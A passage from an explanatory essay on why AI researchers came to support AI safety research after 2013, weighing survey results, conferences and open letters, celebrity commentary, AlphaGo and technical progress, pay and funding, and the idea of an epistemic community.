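The same survey gives some support to Crawford's side of the dispute over present harms. Respondents rated thirteen problems that governments and companies should manage over the next ten years. The top five were bias in criminal justice, surveillance, privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and failures of critical AI systems. The item closest to Russell's concern was making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, which respondents rated as less important than the American public did.

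### What researchers said in public

In May 2015 the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander answered the frequent claim in the press that real AI researchers were not worried. He collected statements by researchers who were, including Russell, Legg, Shanahan and Sutton, and found several that predated Bostrom's book. In 2011, for example, Legg had named AI as his greatest worry for the century. Alexander concluded that the two camps differed less than they seemed. Most of the sceptics he read would have let a few clever people start on the problem, and most of the worried researchers didn't want to stop AI research.

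His list shows that some eminent researchers were worried, but not that such worry was common, since he went looking for them. All four named above had also been guests in San Juan that January. His conclusion about the two camps has held up better, because the anonymous respondents of 2016 held much the same view, that the problem was real and worth somebody's time, but probably not their own.

Krueger, who entered the field in 2013, says that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in it. This seems to contradict the survey, but they can both be true if he is describing norms and the survey measured attitudes. Seven in ten respondents granted Russell's argument some importance on a confidential form, but few may have raised it with colleagues. Still, the survey fits polite indifference at least as well as it fits a taboo. Researchers who avoided the subject need not have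 been hiding their views, since 63% of respondents thought the problem was less valuable to work on than their own.

Krueger now also runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same article, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He had posted this publicly under his own name, adding that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" it. In 2013, Krueger's labmates in Montreal had looked at him as if he were mad when he said something similar over drinks. Because Hubinger works on alignment, his view doesn't show what most researchers think, but he evidently doesn't expect to lose his standing by stating it.

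### Meetings and letters

An explanation of the change should fit both its timing and the people who changed. FLI's conference and open letter came before its grants and before the founding of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, so their timing fits a cause of what researchers did in 2015 and 2016. Several of the same people were also involved in all of these.

FLI's San Juan conference came too late to have caused the original concern. Russell was speaking about the control of AI in 2013. DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board in January 2014, Horvitz proposed his hundred-year study soon afterwards, and Hardt and Barocas held the first fairness workshop three weeks before the conference. FLI seems to have gathered people who were already concerned, in different ways, and shown them and others how many they were.

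Some researchers changed their attitudes without being persuaded of anything new. Horvitz changed his advice to colleagues between 2009 and 2015 but did not come to expect an intelligence explosion. Meetings and letters probably did not mainly change beliefs about superintelligence, since half of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 considered the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely wrong than right.

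### Famous commentators

Galanos argues that what he calls prestigious commentators, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, were influential. They had earned their authority in physics and business, and from 2014 they extended it to AI, where they had no particular expertise. Journalists and policymakers listened to them more than to most people who built AI systems.

The dates fit well with the view that publicity prompted the discussion. Hawking's article appeared in May 2014, Musk compared AI to a demon in October, and the long email thread in Bengio's group followed early in 2015. Krueger also thinks that deep learning researchers engaged with the subject only because the publicity forced them to.

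But this explains why researchers paid attention much better than it explains why any of them agreed. The commentators reached the public, and the AI researchers who took notice were often annoyed. Selman and Krakovna complained about the coverage, Etzioni wrote his article partly in reaction to it, and one of the AAAI fellows he quoted made a comparison to Donald Trump. A researcher who signed the open letter to calm people down was responding to Musk, but not in the way Musk intended. Famous people may have made silence awkward for researchers, who then had to rebut the fears, take them up, or, like Dietterich and Horvitz, do some of both.

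The four explanations overlap. Musk, for example, was a famous commentator, spoke in San Juan, signed the letter, and paid for the grants.

### Technical progress and AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The conference, the letters, the first grants and the founding of OpenAI all came earlier, so the match cannot have caused them, although it is often named as the moment when people in the field began to take powerful AI seriously.

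AlphaGo may have affected the 2016 survey, which began less than two months after the match. No survey from just before the match exists for comparison, but the answers don't suggest that respondents were awed by AlphaGo. Grace and colleagues asked how long it would be before a program could beat the best players after practising only as much as they do, and the median answer was nearly 18 years. AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games, compared with probably about 50,000 for Lee.

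More gradual, broader progress in AI is a better candidate for the cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Selman both credited it at the time, and deep learning had been succeeding publicly since 2012. In 2016, 67% of survey respondents said that machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% said the reverse. The median career was six years long, so its second half began in about 2013.

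Support for safety research at first rose without researchers expecting powerful AI much sooner. If progress had raised support by making powerful AI seem nearer, their forecasts should have moved closer too. By one method of calculation, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of matching or surpassing people moved from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2019. AI Impacts calculated 2061 for 2016 and 2059 for 2022. Over those years, support for more safety research rose from 48% to 68% on Zhang and colleagues' broader definition, and to 69% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Between 2022 and 2024, after ChatGPT appeared, the forecast date moved 17 years earlier, to 2042, but support for safety research rose by only about three points.

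Growing fear of extinction does not explain the earlier rise either. The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019.

Progress in AI could still have changed researchers' attitudes through its practical uses. By 2019 companies were putting machine learning into cars, hospitals and courtrooms, and researchers could want those systems to behave well without expecting superintelligence. This fits the high ratings that respondents gave to autonomous vehicles and criminal justice. It also suggests that many of the people who came to favour "AI safety" were thinking more of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than of Bostrom, though nobody asked them which they had in mind.

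### Money and jobs

The grants from FLI and Open Philanthropy clearly changed what some people worked on. But the money arrived after the open letter, and there was too little of it to explain the opinions of 48% of the researchers who published at two large conferences. Grants can better explain the number of safety papers than the number of researchers who favour safety research.

Much larger sums came from companies. Belfield cites a newspaper report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found little sign that researchers in companies had adopted their employers' interests, though they report only one relevant comparison, in which company and university researchers did not differ significantly on how much of their work they should share.

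Belfield sees researchers' high pay as a source of power. Companies had to compete for a small number of researchers, could not easily replace them, and depended on them to keep products running. He quotes Hassabis telling researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. High pay therefore helps explain why Google's employees could act on their attitudes in 2018, but not where those attitudes came from. The norm against weapons work might also weaken if employers needed people less, which is more worrying now that AI systems write much of the code.

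### Experts with a common aim

Belfield also describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect in their field, standards for judging claims, and a policy they want adopted. A standard example is the scientists and strategists who helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible. Such experts tend to be persuasive when the issue is prominent but uncertain, they can reach decision-makers early, and they are more united than their opponents. In 2020 Belfield judged that AI researchers met most of these conditions, though he expected their influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed.

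Unity was the condition he was least sure would last, and the surveys support his doubt. Researchers came close to a common policy on autonomous weapons in 2019, but they split almost evenly three ways on the pace of AI development in 2024. These results suggest that AI researchers can form an epistemic community on particular questions but are not one in general.

Seth Baum, who later tried to reconcile the near-term and long-term factions, wrote a paper on how such a community should treat its own reluctant members. He distinguished measures that make researchers want to build safe and beneficial AI from those that use rules or rewards to get them to build it, whether or not they want to. He thought people in the field had given too much attention to the second kind. A researcher who resents a rule will look for the easiest way to satisfy it, so the success of rules depends partly on persuasion.

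On this view, the organisers in San Juan did well to invite guests to discuss what could be done and to avoid accusing them of recklessness. A rule that NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) introduced in 2020 offers a partial test. The conference required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact with their papers, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. A year earlier, 59% of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey had said that institutions should review research that might do harm before publishing it, so the conference was imposing something that most of them already said they wanted. Baum's distinction is less useful for companies in a race, where researchers may all want to be careful but still need a rule to stop a rival from being careless.

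In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea of an epistemic community to a smaller group, the people around effective altruism and the study of existential risk who made AI safety a field. They described how this group passes on its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and cash-prize competitions. A student might read a forum, choose a degree on its advice, win an essay prize, and take the group's ideas into a job at an AI company or in government.

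The field may also have changed through its recruits. The explanations based on meetings, celebrities and AlphaGo concern people who were already AI researchers, while Ahmed and colleagues describe a way of producing new researchers whose views are already formed when they enter the field. This group is small next to the tens of thousands who now publish on AI, so it could hardly account for most of the 72%, but it may account for many of the people who do the safety research that the 72% want.

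Their list includes forecasting, and the surveys of researchers are a form of forecasting. Grace and her co-authors worked at AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and Yale. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and FLI and Open Philanthropy for supporting it. Much of the evidence on AI researchers' attitudes therefore comes from people who hoped those attitudes would change. Grace and her co-authors did publish their questions and response rates. Toby Walsh surveyed a broader group of AI and robotics experts in 2017 and got similar dates for human-level AI, but he did not ask whether they wanted more research on safety.
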